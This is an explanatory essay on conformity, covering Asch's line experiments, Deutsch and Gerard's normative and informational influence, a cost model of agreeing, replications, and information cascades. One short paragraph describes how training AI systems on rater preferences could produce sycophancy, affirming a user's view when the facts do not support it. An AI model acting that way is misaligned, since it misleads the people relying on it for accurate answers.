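# Conformity as a strategy and why agreement can be rewarded over independent thinking

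## What conformity is and how agreeing can pay

Conformity is changing what one says, does or believes to be closer to what others say, do or believe. Suppose a company's managers are about to approve a new product, and everyone who has spoken so far expects about 16,000 customers in the first year. One manager has independently estimated 10,000, and with that few the product would lose money. When the chair asks for her estimate, she can give it, agree with 16,000, or name a number in between.

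If she disagreed, she would hold up the meeting and contradict people she has to work with tomorrow, one of whom may decide on her promotion. Agreeing also has a downside if she turns out to be right. But the others may know something about the market that she doesn't, in which case it makes sense to move towards their figure. So she could gain from agreeing in more than one way, and nobody could tell from her answer which gain had motivated her.

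In a 2004 review of research on social influence, the psychologists Cialdini and Goldstein define conformity as changing one's behaviour to match the responses of others. If the manager had reached 16,000 from her own figures, she would have been agreeing honestly rather than conforming, and her colleagues would have gained a second opinion. If she reached it by listening to them, her agreement only repeats their opinion. The psychologist Solomon Asch wrote in 1955, in a passage reprinted in a Macmillan textbook, that consensus is productive only when each person contributes independently, out of experience and insight.

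Obedience is a response to an order, as when a manager signs a plan because the chair tells her to, whereas people conform without being asked. Imitation is harder to separate from conformity. It means copying an act, such as a gesture or an accent, with or without a view on whether the act is right, and Cialdini and Goldstein treat unconscious mimicry of posture and facial expression as a kind of conformity. Judgements and opinions are more useful for studying agreement, because researchers can compare what a person says with that person's private view or with the facts.

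### Two motives and two outcomes

The standard account of why people conform comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which criticized earlier researchers for lumping different pressures together as "group" influence. Deutsch and Gerard defined informational influence as an influence to accept what one learns from another person as evidence about reality, so people follow others because they may be right. They defined normative influence as an influence to conform with another's "positive expectations", so people follow others to win approval or avoid disapproval. Meeting these expectations brings good feeling and solidarity, while failing to meet them brings alienation.

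Normative and informational influence usually occur together, and Cialdini and Goldstein still found them hard to separate half a century after Deutsch and Gerard distinguished them. But either can occur alone. A person may say something she doesn't believe in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's claim as evidence without wanting to please him. Deutsch and Gerard also counted people's expectations of themselves as a source of normative influence, which later writers often forget. Someone who would feel ashamed of misreporting what she saw is therefore under normative influence that pushes her to be honest.

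A person who conforms may agree aloud while privately believing something else, which is called public compliance, or may come to believe what the group says, which is called private acceptance. In the 1950s, Herbert Kelman similarly sorted social influence into compliance, identification (roughly, adopting a view because of who holds it) and internalization, and asked when the resulting change is superficial and temporary and when it lasts.

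Textbooks pair each motive for conforming with a result. BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* gives private acceptance as the normal outcome of informational influence, and many researchers have assumed that normative influence produces mainly compliance. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) based an experiment on that pairing in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*. Each of 21 women sat with three actors and judged the shade of a square on a scale from 1 to 99. On most trials the actors named a shade about 15 points off. When participants typed their answers privately, they moved 1.53 points towards the actors' answers. When they had to speak, they moved a further 2.80 points. Sowden and colleagues interpret the first shift as acceptance and the second as compliance, though the two did not differ significantly in size in this small sample.

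The measurement is useful, but the labels rest on the assumption that wanting approval cannot change what a person privately thinks. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, reviewed evidence that it can. In an experiment by Lundgren and Prislin, people who wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner chose to read arguments on the partner's side, produced thoughts favourable to that side, and voiced attitudes to match. They kept those attitudes when asked again in private, so in trying to please they had persuaded themselves. Kassin and Kiechel got a starker result by falsely accusing people of a careless act at a keyboard and producing a witness. Among those who had typed too fast to be sure of their innocence, over half later told someone else that they had done it, and over a third made up details, so most of their confessions were more than a way to end the argument.

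People still want approval in private. Wood describes a study by Baldwin and Holmes in which women who had just thought about two older relatives said they did not much like a sexually explicit text, even though neither relative was there to see their answers.

The pairing is more reliable for informational influence. Someone who takes others' views as evidence has, by definition, changed their private opinion a little, so informational influence cannot end in pure compliance. The change may still be shallow. Wood notes that people who want to be accurate sometimes give a question little thought and change their minds only temporarily.

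Findings also conflict on whether people agree more in public than in private. Wood cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Bond and Smith, which found no such difference across 97 experiments with Asch's line-judging task, in which participants hear others give an obviously wrong answer before their own turn. Deutsch and Gerard did find a difference with the same task. Over 24 trials on which the others were wrong, participants made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind partitions, though some of those behind partitions had not understood that they were anonymous. The pooled studies differ in many ways besides privacy, which could hide a modest effect, so direct comparisons like Deutsch and Gerard's are probably better evidence of whether the gap exists. But they don't show why people agreed, because a view someone still holds in private may have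 begun as a wish to please.

### Agreement as a strategy

Calling conformity a strategy means claiming that it benefits the person who conforms, whether or not they calculate the benefit. A manager who shades her forecast to improve her chances of promotion is following a strategy, and so is one who has learned that meetings go better when she doesn't argue. The sociologist George Homans explained the second kind by reward, holding that people repeat what others approve of (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022, *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*). Mimicry needs even less thought. In experiments that Cialdini and Goldstein review, people copied a stranger's mannerisms without noticing, and they liked partners more when those partners copied them. People copied more when they wanted to get on with the stranger, including when the experimenters had given them that goal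 without their knowledge.

In game theory, a strategy is only a choice with a payoff attached. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012) apply this definition to opinions in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*. They start from an old model in which each person repeatedly averages her own fixed belief with the opinions her neighbours express, and show that this averaging is mathematically the same as minimising a certain cost, so a person can follow a strategy in this sense without weighing up her options.

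A cut-down version of their cost makes the manager's problem concrete. It is an illustration, and the numbers come from no real meeting. Let t be her private estimate, g the group's view and r the figure she states. Her cost is

a(r − t)² + b(r − g)²

where a is the cost of error, as she judges it from her own estimate, and b is the cost of disagreement. Because of the squares, a gap twice as wide hurts four times as much. The cost is lowest where its slope, 2a(r − t) + 2b(r − g), equals zero, and solving for r gives

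r = (a t + b g) / (a + b)

This is a weighted average of what she thinks and what the group thinks. Her figure is t = 10 and the group's is g = 16, both in thousands of customers. If error matters twice as much to her as disagreement, so that a = 2 and b = 1, her best statement is (20 + 16) / 3 = 12, or 12,000 customers.

| She states | Cost of error | Cost of disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
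| 10 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 11 | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 16 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The first step away from her honest answer of 10 brings the largest net gain. Moving to 11 adds 2 to the penalty for error and takes 11 off the penalty for disagreement, so with penalties of this shape anyone who minds disagreement at all will shade her statement a little. This result depends on the penalties growing with the square of the gap. If both grew in simple proportion to the gap, each step from 10 would add 2 and remove 1, and she would do best to state 10. She would also do best to state 10 if she had to choose between 10 and 16, as in a yes-or-no vote, because the total penalty would be 36 for 10 and 72 for 16. Sowden and colleagues similarly object that Asch's task offers three answers, two of them plainly wrong, so participants must feel a good deal of pressure before it shows in their answers.

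Normative influence enters this model through b, and informational influence enters through t, because a speaker who takes the group's view as evidence revises her own estimate before she speaks. *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity* (Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner, 2014) separates the two in a similar way. In its model, a speaker states (1 − δ)x + δq, where x is her true opinion, q is the group's, and δ is her degree of conformity. Here δ corresponds to b / (a + b), which is one third in the manager's case. Suppose instead that the manager finds her colleagues' confidence persuasive, revises her estimate from 10 to 12, and does not care what they think of her. She again states 12, so someone reading the minutes could not tell whether she had changed her mind or given in to social pressure.

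For Buechel and colleagues, the first term stands for the discomfort of misstating one's opinion, not for the loss from being wrong. Both belong in a, but they can occur separately, since a speaker with no stake in the outcome may still hate to misreport. Their δ can also be negative, for people who like to differ; at minus one third, the manager would exaggerate her doubts and state 8. The simple model omits the self-persuasion that Wood describes. It keeps t fixed, whereas a manager who has argued for 12 in public may believe 12 by the following week.

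Bindel and colleagues also work out what happens when everyone faces such costs. Suppose three people in a row hold private opinions of 0, ½ and 1, and each minds disagreement only with immediate neighbours. The outer two settle at ¼ and ¾, for a total cost of 3/8. The lowest possible total is 1/3, which would require them to move further, to 1/3 and 2/3. By this measure people conform too little, because each ignores the discomfort her dissent causes her neighbours. But the measure leaves out whether anyone is right, which would matter to a company about to launch a product.

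Nobody has measured a and b directly, but several experiments can be interpreted as changing one or the other. Paying individuals for accuracy should raise a. *Conformity* (Adetula, Adetula and colleagues) describes a Swiss replication of Asch by Franzen and Mader in which a franc for each correct answer cut errors from 33% to 25%. Committing to an answer first has a much larger effect. When Deutsch and Gerard had participants write down their own judgement before hearing the others, face-to-face errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67. The effect of having to justify a decision varies. Cialdini and Goldstein report that people who must justify a decision to someone whose opinion they know tend to move towards that opinion, but in one experiment participants who had also been primed to be accurate resisted doing so.

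An audience raises b, as the gap between 7.08 and 5.92 errors suggests, and so does the listener's rank. In *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes*, participants rated abstract images twice and shifted more towards a superior's rating than an inferior's, especially when their answers were public. Shared stakes had the most striking effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five groups that made the fewest errors, and these anonymous participants averaged 12.47 errors, against 5.92 without the prize. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the group, and nobody in the comparison condition did. A prize could also make the others' answers look more careful, which would shift t rather than b. Deutsch and Gerard thought this unlikely, because participants in both conditions had reason to believe that the others were trying to be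 right, but they could not rule it out because they counted only stated answers.

Developers train many AI systems to give the answers that human raters prefer. If raters favour agreement, as colleagues and superiors often do, this training could produce sycophancy, a tendency to affirm a user's view even when the facts don't support it.

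## How often people yield to a unanimous group

To measure how often people yield to a group, a researcher needs a question those people would answer correctly on their own, because someone who follows the group on a harder question may simply be learning from it. Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines. He published a first account in 1951. His much fuller account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), covered 123 participants at three colleges, all white men aged 17 to 25.

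### Asch's 18 trials

Each participant joined a group of other students, usually seven to nine, in a classroom. The experimenter put up one card with a single vertical line, the standard, and another with three numbered lines. Everyone had to say aloud, in seating order, which of the three matched the standard. The other students were confederates of the experimenter and had rehearsed giving the same wrong answer on certain trials. They left the participant the next-to-last seat, so he heard all but one of their answers before giving his own. They spoke firmly but did not argue with him, look straight at him or show surprise at his answers.

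The confederates were right on the first two trials. On the third, the standard was 3 inches long and they all matched it with a line of 3¾ inches. On the fourth, they matched a 5-inch line with a 4-inch one. They were right again on the fifth, which Asch hoped would make them seem trustworthy, and wrong on the next four. The same nine comparisons were then repeated without a pause, for a total of 18 trials. The 12 trials on which the confederates gave the wrong answer were called critical trials.

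The table lists the critical comparisons in order. The percentages follow from Asch's counts of wrong answers.

| Standard (inches) | Choices | Confederates' answer | Participants wrong, first time | Participants wrong, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3¾, 4¼, 3 | 3¾ | 17% | 35% |
| 5 | 5, 4, 6½ | 4 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 3¾, 4¼, 3 | 4¼ | 24% | 36% |
| 8 | 6¼, 8, 6¾ | 6¾ | 54% | 51% |
| 5 | 5, 4, 6½ | 6½ | 37% | 29% |
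| 8 | 6¼, 8, 6¾ | 6¼ | 43% | 41% |

Over all 12 critical trials, 36.8% of the answers were wrong. Asch also had 37 students write down their answers without knowing anyone else's, and they made three mistakes in 444 answers, or 0.7%. So nearly all the errors in the groups came from hearing the confederates. Participants yielded more often when the lines were long, but the size of the confederates' error made no clear difference within the range tested. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes another version in which some participants went along with errors of 7 inches.

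People differed a great deal in how often they yielded. Of the 123 participants, 29 (24%) never gave a wrong answer, while six gave one on every critical trial. The median was three errors out of 12, which is lower than the average of 4.4 because 35 people yielded eight times or more. Three-quarters of participants yielded at least once, but nearly two-thirds of the answers were correct. Asch stressed how many answers were correct. He thought the lines themselves had influenced people more than the majority had, and he objected to theories that treated submission as the normal result of social influence.

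Most people who yielded did so early. Of the 94 who yielded, 54 had done so by the second critical trial, and only seven first yielded in the second half of the session. The average number of errors rose only slightly, from 2.11 in the first half to 2.29 in the second, so repeated contradiction did not wear people down much over a 20-minute session. Asch suspected that participants felt committed to whichever course they had first taken in public, whether that was yielding or staying independent.

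Some participants compromised between the correct answer and the group's. On certain trials, the confederates chose the worst line, and the other wrong line was between theirs and the correct one in length. Participants chose this intermediate line in 49 of their 178 errors (28%) on those trials. When the correct line was instead between the two wrong ones, choosing the wrong line that the confederates had not chosen would have been no compromise, and participants did so in only one of 81 errors. Most participants did not notice that there were two kinds of trial, and Asch had trouble explaining the difference to them afterwards.

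### What participants said afterwards

Asch interviewed each participant right after the session and excluded those who had clearly realised that the disagreement was staged. The rest had first looked for harmless explanations, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions or an optical illusion. As the disagreement went on, many began to worry about their own eyesight or judgement, but as far as Asch could tell, nobody worried about the group's eyesight or judgement, even when they were sure the group was wrong.

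Feeling uneasy did not predict yielding. Of 44 participants Asch asked, 82% said the disagreements had concerned them, and the independent ones said so as often as the others. Feeling tempted to agree predicted yielding better, since 45% of people with two or fewer errors admitted being tempted to answer as the group did, compared with 85% of those with three or more.

The most common explanation among people who yielded was that they could not bear to stand out when doing so might reveal a defect. "It was more pleasant to agree than to disagree," said one participant who had made ten errors. Others decided that so many people could not be mistaken and tried to see what the group saw. One reported trying to shrink a line mentally. A very few insisted to the end that every answer they gave had looked right to them.

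Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a summary for students, concludes that most yielding was normative and that participants privately knew the majority was wrong. Asch's interviews support this in many cases but also show a good deal of real doubt. He asked participants whether a ruler would have proved them right when they disagreed with the group. Of those who had never yielded, 87% thought it would, compared with only 41% of those who had yielded 8 to 11 times, so most of the heavy yielders lacked confidence even in the answers they had stood by.

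Their accounts may not be reliable, however. On average, participants underestimated by four trials how often they had gone against their own first choice, and some who had done so ten times remembered only one or two. Asch put this down mainly to reluctance to admit yielding. The same reluctance could lead someone to claim that he had thought the group was right, which is less embarrassing than having been afraid to look odd. The interviews therefore show that both motives were at work, but not how many errors each caused.

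Neither motive explains another group of participants, who came to believe that the majority was probably right but still reported what they themselves saw because they understood that to be their job. One of them, an 18-year-old who yielded once, said that given the others' opinions, he would call himself wrong. He privately accepted the group's view but publicly contradicted it, which is the reverse of public compliance. Someone can doubt his own judgement and still give an independent answer if he thinks his task is to report what he sees rather than to be right.

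### Allies, numbers and privacy

In other experiments by Asch, conformity fell by about 80% when a single confederate dissented from the majority, according to Simply Psychology. That would lower a rate of 37% to about 7%. Themantic Education describes a version in which all the confederates answered correctly at first and gradually switched to the wrong answer, until all of them were wrong by the sixth trial. Participants stayed independent as long as one other person opposed the group, and yielded more once they were alone.

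This is a large effect, but it does not settle why people yield, because an ally helps in two ways. He is a second witness, which weakens the evidence that the participant has misjudged the line, and he saves the participant from disagreeing alone. If people only counted witnesses, going from eight against one to seven against two should not have changed their answers so much. Either they valued the company, or they treated a unanimous group as far better evidence than a nearly unanimous one.

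Adding people to the majority had little effect beyond a certain point. Deutsch and Gerard note that Asch found three confederates about as effective as eight, and in the 1956 experiment the few groups with only five or six gave the same results as the larger ones. This fits both the desire to be right and the desire to avoid embarrassment. Some of Asch's participants suspected that the others were copying the first speaker rather than judging independently, in which case five more people would add little evidence. They would also add little embarrassment if participants minded being the only one to disagree, however many people were on the other side.

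Hiding participants from the group separates the motives better, because they can still use the others' answers as evidence but face little risk of disapproval. Deutsch and Gerard designed an experiment to do this with 101 students at New York University. In the face-to-face version, each participant sat with three confederates. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat between partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each believed he was Subject No. 3 and that the lights on his panel showed the choices of the other three, but a hidden accomplice controlled the lights.

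Participants were wrong 30% of the time face to face and 25% of the time behind the partitions. Since Asch's students were wrong less than 1% of the time when judging alone, most of the yielding seems to have continued without an audience. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were taking the others' judgements as evidence about the lines. The comparison probably overstates how much people yielded for this reason, since some of those behind the partitions did not feel anonymous.

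Uncertainty increased yielding slightly. Deutsch and Gerard ran half of the trials with the lines in view and half from memory, taking the lines away about three seconds before the first person answered. Across all their conditions, participants averaged 2.20 errors with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. The order of the trials mattered more. People who began with the memory trials averaged 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Following the others when they were unsure apparently made it easier for people to keep following them when they could see the lines.

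In one of Deutsch and Gerard's variations, anonymous participants wrote their own judgement on a child's writing pad with a plastic sheet that wipes clean when lifted. They then saw the others' answers, pressed a button to give their own, and erased what they had written, knowing that nobody would read it. Their error rate was 16%, compared with 25% for anonymous participants who did not write first. The others' answers were equally good evidence in both conditions, and neither condition had an audience to please. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that writing kept people from misremembering their first judgement after seeing the others' answers, and also made that judgement feel less tentative. If so, some of the errors in the original anonymous condition came from people who had not quite made up their minds before they saw the others' answers. Many of Asch's participants had discovered this themselves,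 and told him that they had started choosing a line before the first person spoke.

### Later decades and other countries

By the 1990s, researchers had repeated Asch's line experiment many times and disagreed about whether the result depended on its time and place. Perrin and Spencer, who failed to reproduce it with British students, called it a "child of its time". A few years later, another team found some conformity in Britain and suggested that the Falklands war had made the country more cohesive. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, were wary of explanations that researchers came up with after seeing their results. They also pointed out that single experiments of this kind are imprecise. One of Asch's own figures had a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way.

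Bond and Smith pooled 133 studies from 17 countries, all using Asch's line task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. To compare countries, they used three international surveys of values, each with some measure of individualism and collectivism. People in a collectivist culture are expected to put the goals of their family, workplace or other group ahead of their own when the two conflict. Collectivist countries tended to show more conformity, whichever survey was used.

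Because the surveys agree, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire. It is still a correlation between countries, which differ in many ways besides collectivism. Bond and Smith could adjust for factors such as the size of the majority, but no one can randomly assign a country's culture. The line task may also be a poor test of whether collectivism increases conformity. People who defer to family and colleagues have no obvious reason to defer to students they have never met, and one experiment with Japanese students found less conformity than Deutsch and Gerard had found in New York.

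Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern and analysed data from 202 of them. Each student sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line comparisons. Participants who were paid only a flat fee answered those six wrongly 33% of the time, and the rate for individual comparisons ranged from 10% to 47%. Nobody judged the lines alone, and some of the lines were close in length, so a few of the errors may have been ordinary mistakes. But participants almost never erred when the confederates were right.

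Franzen and Mader call their 33% a perfect replication of Asch's 36.8%. It is also above the 25% average they give for 44 close replications in Bond and Smith's analysis. Other recent experiments found 35% among 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina and 25% among 40 male students in Japan. People clearly still yield to unanimous groups, but Franzen and Mader studied students in Bern, so their result can't show whether Americans yield less than they did in the 1950s.

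After judging the lines, the same participants answered five political questions aloud. Franzen and Mader drew lots to decide which of two scripts the confederates would follow, so on each question some participants heard a unanimous yes and the others a unanimous no.

| Should Switzerland give... | Participants saying yes after a unanimous yes | Participants saying yes after a unanimous no |
|---|---|---|
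| the federal government more power? | 27% | 3% |
| trade unions more power? | 72% | 29% |
| the employers' association more power? | 44% | 6% |
| citizens more liberties? | 81% | 33% |
| companies more freedom? | 46% | 8% |

Franzen and Mader report the average gap of 38 percentage points as a conformity rate of 38%. If nobody deliberately opposed the group, this is the share of participants whose answer depended on which way the group went. But each of them would have said either yes or no alone, so one of the two scripts matched the answer they would have given anyway. On average, then, about 19% gave an answer they would not have given alone. With the lines, by contrast, nearly all of the 33% gave such an answer.

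An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield did include people who answered alone. He asked Americans whether a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who heard no other opinions, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of the 50 who believed the rest of their group had agreed. Franzen and Mader point out that his samples were small. Because his participants answered anonymously, a wish to avoid disapproval is a less likely explanation than it would be in Bern.

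Franzen and Mader also tested their participants' intelligence, self-esteem, need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly related to yielding, and more open people yielded less. A strong need for approval went with slightly more yielding among women, and not among men. If people agree in order to gain approval, as the normative account holds, this link should have been stronger. But the evidence against that account is weak, because the questionnaires were short and Franzen and Mader themselves doubt whether they measured the traits well enough.

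### Students, stakes and strangers

Most of the participants' answers in Asch's experiments were independent, and critics often cite this against the usual reading that he showed people are sheep. Replications found the same pattern. In Bern, two-thirds of answers were correct even without payment. But the correct answers were obvious, and a few strangers reading from a script were enough to make participants answer wrongly a third of the time. Whether that rate seems high or low depends on how much conformity one expected.

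Another complaint is that nearly all the participants were students. In *The Limits of Conformity*, Franzen and Wöhner recruited 201 Bern residents from the general population and had them respond to political statements in front of confederates. Conformity was almost as strong as among students when the statements were fairly neutral and easy to agree with, but it weakened as they became more extreme. It was stronger when the confederates dressed well and claimed prestigious jobs than when they dressed simply and claimed humbler ones. The conference abstract gives no percentages, so the size of these differences is unclear, but the result for extreme statements suggests a limit to conformity that the line task could not have revealed.

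Asch's participants also lost nothing by being wrong, and might have cared more about accuracy if something had depended on it. Franzen and Mader paid about half of their participants a franc for each correct answer, but this lowered the error rate in that group only to 25%. Payment therefore prevented some of the yielding, but most of it remained. Franzen and Mader acknowledge that a franc is a small sum, and a larger one might have had more effect. Earlier experiments with payment had given conflicting results.

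The remaining objection is that the confederates in Bern and in Deutsch and Gerard's groups were strangers, whom participants would never have to face again. But at the first of Asch's three colleges, a small private one, the confederates were often acquaintances of the participant and sometimes friends. Participants there were wrong 33.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two, and the differences were not statistically significant. This puzzled Asch, because these students had seemed to him the most torn. But their college had trained them to think for themselves, which could have offset the pressure from people they knew.

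People will even follow a group of bots. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 participants at Heidelberg University answered quiz questions and gave their views on economic policy, then did both again after seeing the replies of three simple programs, which the instructions described as bots. On the quiz, participants made 63% of the possible switches to the bots' answers, after subtracting moves away from the bots. Many did not know the answers, so switching may have been sensible. On the policy questions, they moved 23% of the way towards the bots' position, which is harder to explain as learning. However, the bots had names and faces, and 90% of participants did not mention that they were bots when describing them afterwards, so some may have responded to them as they would to people.

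None of this shows how much more people yield to those they know. Franzen and Mader leave the question to future research and point out that friends might also be more tolerant of dissent. The older evidence that Bond and Smith review is mixed. Williams and Sogon found much more conformity in Japan when the majority were the participant's friends, but Matsuda, also in Japan, varied the relationship in three ways and did not find the differences he expected. The best clue may come from Deutsch and Gerard, who offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups. The offer roughly doubled errors, even among strangers who could not see one another.

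## Following others because they may be right

Someone who cares only about being right often does best by copying other people, because they may have evidence she lacks. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues argue in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) that humans and other animals evolved to learn from others for this reason. They also list cases where copying goes wrong, such as patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. Each patient had a reason to copy the earlier refusals, since a refusal is some evidence of a defect.

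### Counting opinions as evidence

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the managers from the earlier example have to vote yes or no on the new product, and that they start out thinking success and failure equally likely. Each runs her own market test, which gives the right answer two times in three. A favourable test is twice as probable if the product will succeed (2/3) as if it will fail (1/3), so it doubles the odds on success. An unfavourable test halves them. After f favourable tests and u unfavourable ones, the odds on success are

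2^(f − u) to 1

A manager whose own test was unfavourable puts the odds of success at 1 to 2. If she learns that one colleague's test was favourable, the odds become even. A second favourable test makes success twice as likely as failure, and a third raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. She should then vote yes, against her own evidence. If her test were better than her colleagues', she would need more favourable results from them to change her mind. With a test that is right nine times in ten, her odds would be 9 to 1 against success, and she would need four favourable results, because three would multiply the odds of success by only 8, while four would multiply them by 16.

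This arithmetic assumes that the tests go wrong independently. If three colleagues favour the product because they all read the same market report, and the report is as reliable as one test, their opinions together only double the odds. That exactly cancels her own test, so she should be undecided rather than 80% sure. The same problem arises when people have listened to each other, because each is partly repeating what the others said.

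Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested whether people allow for this. Each participant in turn received a private number and estimated the sum of everyone's numbers so far. Anyone who could trust the previous estimate only had to add her own number to it. If the first three numbers were 3, 2 and 4, the estimates should have been 3, 5 and 9. A third participant who added both earlier estimates to her own number would have reached 12, counting the 3 twice. Three-quarters of participants did the sum correctly. The other quarter neglected the repetition, which led to too much imitation and slightly worse estimates. The task was easy because everyone knew exactly who had seen what, whereas a manager in an office rarely knows which of her colleagues have been talking to each other.

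Most of the participants' answers in Asch's line experiment went against the group, but Bayes' rule implies that they should have yielded more often if they believed the others were honest, judged independently and could see as well as they could. People who judged the lines alone gave 441 right answers and three wrong ones, so the odds that any one person's answer was right were about 147 to 1. The first person to disagree with a participant would therefore have cancelled out his own impression, and the second would have put the odds at 147 to 1 against him. However, some participants suspected the others of copying the first speaker, and some thought their job was to report what they saw, and either belief would justify disagreeing with the group.

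### How a cascade starts

Suppose the managers vote one after another, and each hears the earlier votes but not the test results behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) analysed this situation in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade starts when someone's best choice is to follow the earlier choices, whatever her own evidence suggests. In the model, everyone reasons correctly and nobody minds disagreeing with the others. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

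Ann votes first and has only her own test to go on, so she follows its result. If she votes yes, Bob can infer that her test was favourable. He then votes yes if his own test was favourable too. If his was unfavourable, the two tests cancel and he tosses a coin. After a yes from Ann, he therefore votes yes with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 if the product will succeed, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 if it will fail. Multiplying by the probability that Ann votes yes in each case gives the first row of the table, and the other rows follow in the same way.

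| First two votes | Probability if the product will succeed | Probability if it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| Both no | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Carol votes third. If she has heard two yes votes, the odds on success are 5 to 2 rather than 4 to 1, because Bob may have voted yes on a coin toss. An unfavourable result from her own test would halve the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours success, so she votes yes whatever her test shows. Dan, who votes fourth, therefore learns nothing from her vote. The odds before he considers his own test are still 5 to 2, so he also votes yes whatever it shows. The same is true of everyone after him, so the 99 yes votes that the hundredth manager hears are no more evidence than the first two.

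Two no votes start a cascade of no votes in the same way. If Ann and Bob disagree, their votes cancel, and Carol is in the position Ann was in at the start. Until a cascade starts, each pair of voters has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct one, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting neither. The chance that no cascade has started after ten votes is (2/9)⁵, or about one in 1,800. Since correct cascades start five times for every two wrong ones, the sequence ends in a correct cascade 5/7 of the time (71%) and in a wrong one 2/7 (29%).

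A manager who ignored everyone else and relied on her own test would be right 67% of the time, so the whole sequence of votes adds less than five percentage points. Sharing test results would help more. If just three managers showed each other their results and went with the majority, they would be right 74% of the time, and 11 would be right 88% of the time.

How often a cascade goes wrong depends partly on what Bob does when the evidence is balanced. If he trusted his own test instead of tossing a coin, two yes votes would mean two favourable tests, and 80% of cascades would be correct. It also depends on who speaks first. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if Ann's test is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob should follow her whatever his own result, so the cascade starts with the second vote. If her test is right 68% of the time, the whole company is right 68% of the time,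 compared with 71% if her test were no better than the rest. They suggest that a group might do better if its best-informed members spoke last, but they doubt that this order would arise by itself, because the best-informed person usually loses the least by deciding early.

A yes-or-no vote is also an unusually poor way to pass on evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by In Ho Lee that people generally settle on the right choice when they can choose from a continuous range. If managers each name an expected number of customers, for example, their colleagues can tell how strong their evidence is. The 29% therefore applies to choices such as buying or not buying, where others see what someone did but not how close the decision was.

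### How little it takes to break one

People in a cascade are close to changing their minds. Suppose that after a long run of yes votes, someone publishes a report unfavourable to the product. Such reports are right only 60% of the time, so they are weaker evidence than any one manager's test. The report cuts the odds of success from 5:2 to 5:3. If the next manager's own test is also unfavourable, it halves the odds to 5:6, and she votes no. Her vote again depends on her own evidence, so the cascade is over, however many people have voted yes.

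Conformity that rests on disapproval is different, because dissenters face more disapproval as more people conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this contrast to explain why some habits persist for generations while fads collapse. The contrast also offers a rough way to tell the two motives apart. If weak public evidence changes what everyone does, they were probably following each other for information, but if behaviour stays the same after strong evidence emerges, something else is probably sustaining it.

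One of their examples is a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. None of them used a new hybrid seed in 1945, but 60% did by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949, only 3% used it, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This fits a cascade that broke, but it fits equally well with each grower trying the corn and disliking it.

Because cascades break so easily, occasional public evidence can correct many of them. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect when private evidence is right three times in four. Without public evidence, 81% of sequences are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. This rises to 86% with an average of one independent piece of public evidence along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

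### Do people copy when they should?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a 1997 laboratory experiment. They picked one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b"s, so a single draw matched the urn's more common letter two times in three. Participants took turns drawing a ball privately and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they were paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it best to follow them. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott replicated the experiment and also tried other payment rules.

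Many participants in a run of identical guesses have drawn a ball that agrees with the others, however, so the run doesn't show that anyone ignored their own evidence. The informative cases are those where someone's own draw points one way and the earlier guesses point more strongly the other way. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to examine these cases. Weizsäcker used what earlier participants had done, mistakes included, to estimate which guess was more likely to be right in each situation. When following the others was the better choice, participants usually didn't. On average, they went against their own draw only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper reported that they earned 53% of what was possible in these situations, barely more than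 they would have earned by guessing at random.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that Weizsäcker's method exaggerated the problem. The experimenters had told participants how reliable the draws were, but Weizsäcker estimated this reliability from the draws that happened to occur. In a small experiment, chance can make copying look better in hindsight than anyone could have known beforehand. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues demonstrated this with model players who judged their situation correctly and made only occasional mistakes. When copying was best, these players copied 88% of the time, but estimating reliability from the draws made it look like 61%.

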